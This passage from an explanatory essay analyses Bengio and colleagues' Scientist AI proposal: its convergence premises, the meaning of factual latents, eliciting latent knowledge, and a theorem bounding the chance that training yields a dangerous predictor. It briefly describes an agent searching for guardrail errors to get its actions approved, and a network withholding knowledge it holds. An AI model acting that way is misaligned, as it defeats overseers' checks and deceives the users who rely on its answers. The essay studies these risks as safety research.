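Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observable variables. These include whatever the learner may observe directly and whatever follows from those observations.

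Suppose a learner considers the one-coin and two-coin boxes equally likely, and so has one bit of uncertainty. If nobody will ever open the box or interfere with the coins, the observable variables carry no information about the number of coins, so the premise holds even though the data never reduce the uncertainty. If people might repeatedly glue the first coin and record the results, those results could supply the whole bit, so the premise holds only if the dataset eventually supplies it. Where experiments are possible, then, the premise is true only if the data will contain the relevant results or something equally informative.

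Critics of the 2025 proposal object that a system that only observes can't work out what causes what, and they are right about passive data in general. Bengio and colleagues exclude models in which an effect comes before its cause. If $X$ always happens before $Y$, this rules out $Y$ as the cause of $X$, but a hidden common cause could still explain both. However, scientific papers report many experiments, and people often write about causes, so the critics probably underestimate how much causal information a predictor could get from text.

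The third premise is that every future variable follows the same mechanism as some past variable, much as the laws of physics are the same tomorrow as today. This lets the predictor reuse what it has learned, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictor can identify the mechanism from past data. The sealed box turns coins into bits by the same rule every day, but the learner still doesn't know the rule. An untried drug may act on the liver through a familiar process, but if two accounts of that process fit all existing records, the predictor will remain uncertain about the drug.

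Finally, Bengio and colleagues assume that the network converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask after deployment, meaning that the share of these questions on which $Q$ and $P_n$ differ noticeably tends to zero as training continues. They derive from this that the network rarely gives a statement a high probability when the posterior gives it a noticeably lower one, a property called epistemic caution. For example, if the network gives a statement a probability above 0.95 and the posterior gives it less than 0.9, the two differ by more than 0.05, so such cases must become rare.

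A unique minimum doesn't guarantee this convergence, because training may never reach that minimum. The 2025 proposal compares the search for good theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, who may never come across some of the highest. Bengio suggests starting the system with every existing scientific theory, so that it at least doesn't overlook ideas people have already had.

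Even if errors are rare, an agent may search for ones that would get its action approved. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio calls the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no neural network is free of mistakes. He would rather train the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that training can keep the agent away from questions on which the guardrail is unreliable.

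### What a factual latent stands for

The predictor also needs "X is true" to have its literal meaning. The phrase might instead come to mean "most people believe X" or "X appears in reliable sources", which would make the predictor's answers more like those of an ordinary language model.

Bengio and colleagues reply with a version of the compression argument. Suppose 200 papers report the melting point of a compound, and recording each figure takes 10 bits, or 2,000 bits in total. Stating the melting point once as a fact takes 30 bits, and confirming that each paper reports this value takes one more bit per paper, for a total of 230. The same fact can also explain textbooks, translations and related measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect factual latents to dominate the posterior for this reason, and because facts usually cause people's beliefs rather than the reverse.

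However, a latent that stands for the accepted melting point would explain the 200 papers just as well, or better if the accepted value is wrong and the papers repeat it. Laboratory readings can distinguish this latent from one that stands for the actual melting point, because they depend on the compound and not on what chemists believe. The readings also help determine what the latent means, since the dataset records them in the same factual form as the latents.

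There are no such readings for people's private motives, and few for many historical events. Bengio and colleagues argue that a deviant meaning would need a longer description and would have to make up for the extra length by explaining more. That seems reasonable, but if both meanings fit every record, the preference for the intended one comes from the prior. The same problem arose with the sensor that could log a leak only when nothing covered it.

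Bengio and colleagues present the dominance of factual latents as an assumption to test. They propose inspecting the Explainer's explanations and comparing answers about whether X is true with answers about whether somebody would say X. They also suggest testing the related assumption that the predictor interprets statements as intended, by checking that its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation and are consistent across contradictory statements. A latent that meant "experts believe X" could pass many of these tests, because experts usually accept paraphrases of what they believe. Cases where later measurements showed that experts were wrong would be more revealing. Even then, the earlier evidence may have supported the experts, so a wrong answer wouldn't prove that the latent had the wrong meaning.

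After a talk in November 2025, someone asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest. He answered that the meaning of the latents might drift (Bengio, 2025, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*). He has arguments that it shouldn't, but said he couldn't completely rule out drift.

### Hidden knowledge and unobservable facts

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in 2021. A network may internally represent that something is true but still output the answer a person would give, because its training data contain only what people say. The Scientist AI design addresses this by letting users ask about facts directly. It also expresses its latent variables in ordinary language and penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

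Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem, because a network could still hold knowledge in internal representations that never reach the Explainer. In the talk, Bengio described the remaining guarantee as asymmetric, because with enough data and computation the system might withhold what it knows but would not lie when it expressed high confidence.

This guarantee covers statements whose truth someone could deduce from the data. Other confident answers need more care. With a strong preference for simplicity, the exact posterior stays nearly certain that the box contains one coin even when it contains two. A predictor that reported this near-certainty would be honest, but a user couldn't tell from the answer alone that it came from the prior and not from the printed bits.

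For statements whose truth nobody can observe, such as what a person intended, Bengio and colleagues promise only a correct report of the posterior. Once the prior and the data are fixed, the statement "the posterior probability that the speaker meant to deceive the listener is between 0.3 and 0.4" is mathematically true or false, and the predictor can settle it with enough computation. If the network's error is at most 0.02, an answer between 0.32 and 0.38 shows that the posterior is between 0.3 and 0.4. The data may still never show whether the speaker meant to deceive the listener.

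### Which safety claims need the right mechanism

The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. It groups all possible predictors by their training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a group. At every stage of training,

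$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C \times R.$$

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every group and training multiplies this share by no more than 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

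This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real networks' errors are often related, since a single misunderstood concept can affect thousands of answers. According to the paper, nobody can compute $R$ or $C$ directly. Researchers could refute a low estimate of $R$ by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

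The theorem doesn't require the predictor to identify the true mechanism, or even to have reached the posterior. But it measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the posterior wrongly assigns an untried drug a low probability of harm, the theorem doesn't count a predictor as dangerous for leading people to use it.

The argument for a fully trained predictor is different. If the network converges to the posterior, and a guardrail based on the posterior is adequate, then the deployed system is safe by the posterior's standard. That the guardrail is adequate is an extra assumption, because many individually acceptable risks can add up. Suppose the chance of a disaster is one in a million when the system releases nothing, and each of 1,000 answers raises its log-odds by 0.01. If these increases add up, the chance rises to about 2%, even though a guardrail that allows increases below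 0.02 would have approved every answer.

| Safety claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Training is unlikely to produce a predictor with a dangerous hidden goal | A low share of dangerous predictors and no strong tendency of training to favour them |
| The predictor admits uncertainty when plausible theories disagree | An honest posterior |
| The guardrail blocks actions that the evidence suggests are too risky | An honest posterior and a suitable threshold |
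| An approved action really has a low risk | A posterior that is right about that action's effects |
| A statement the predictor calls true really is true | Data that settle the statement, and a latent with the intended meaning |

The last two claims don't require the predictor to identify the complete causal model. It can be right about an action if every hypothesis with substantial weight gives nearly the correct answer, as in the example of gluing the second coin. But a single confident mistake about a relevant mechanism can make the guardrail approve a harmful action.

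The 2026 guardrail is also less cautious than the 2024 version when theories disagree. It averages the probability of harm over the posterior instead of using the worst plausible theory's estimate, so it could allow the untried drug that the earlier guardrail would block. A strict threshold could still block the drug, but the designer would have to choose it with such cases in mind.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't show whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a system that also includes independent verification and operational controls. These could catch some harms that the posterior misses, especially if they use tests that were not in the data behind it.

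Critics also commonly argue that a predictor that never acts will fall behind AI agents that run their own experiments. Bengio replies that a predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reveal, and that people or an explicit scaffold can then run it. A later training run could include the results. This would bring back some of the risks of agency, which the guardrail would have to control, but it would also give the predictor evidence about mechanisms that its original dataset did not determine.
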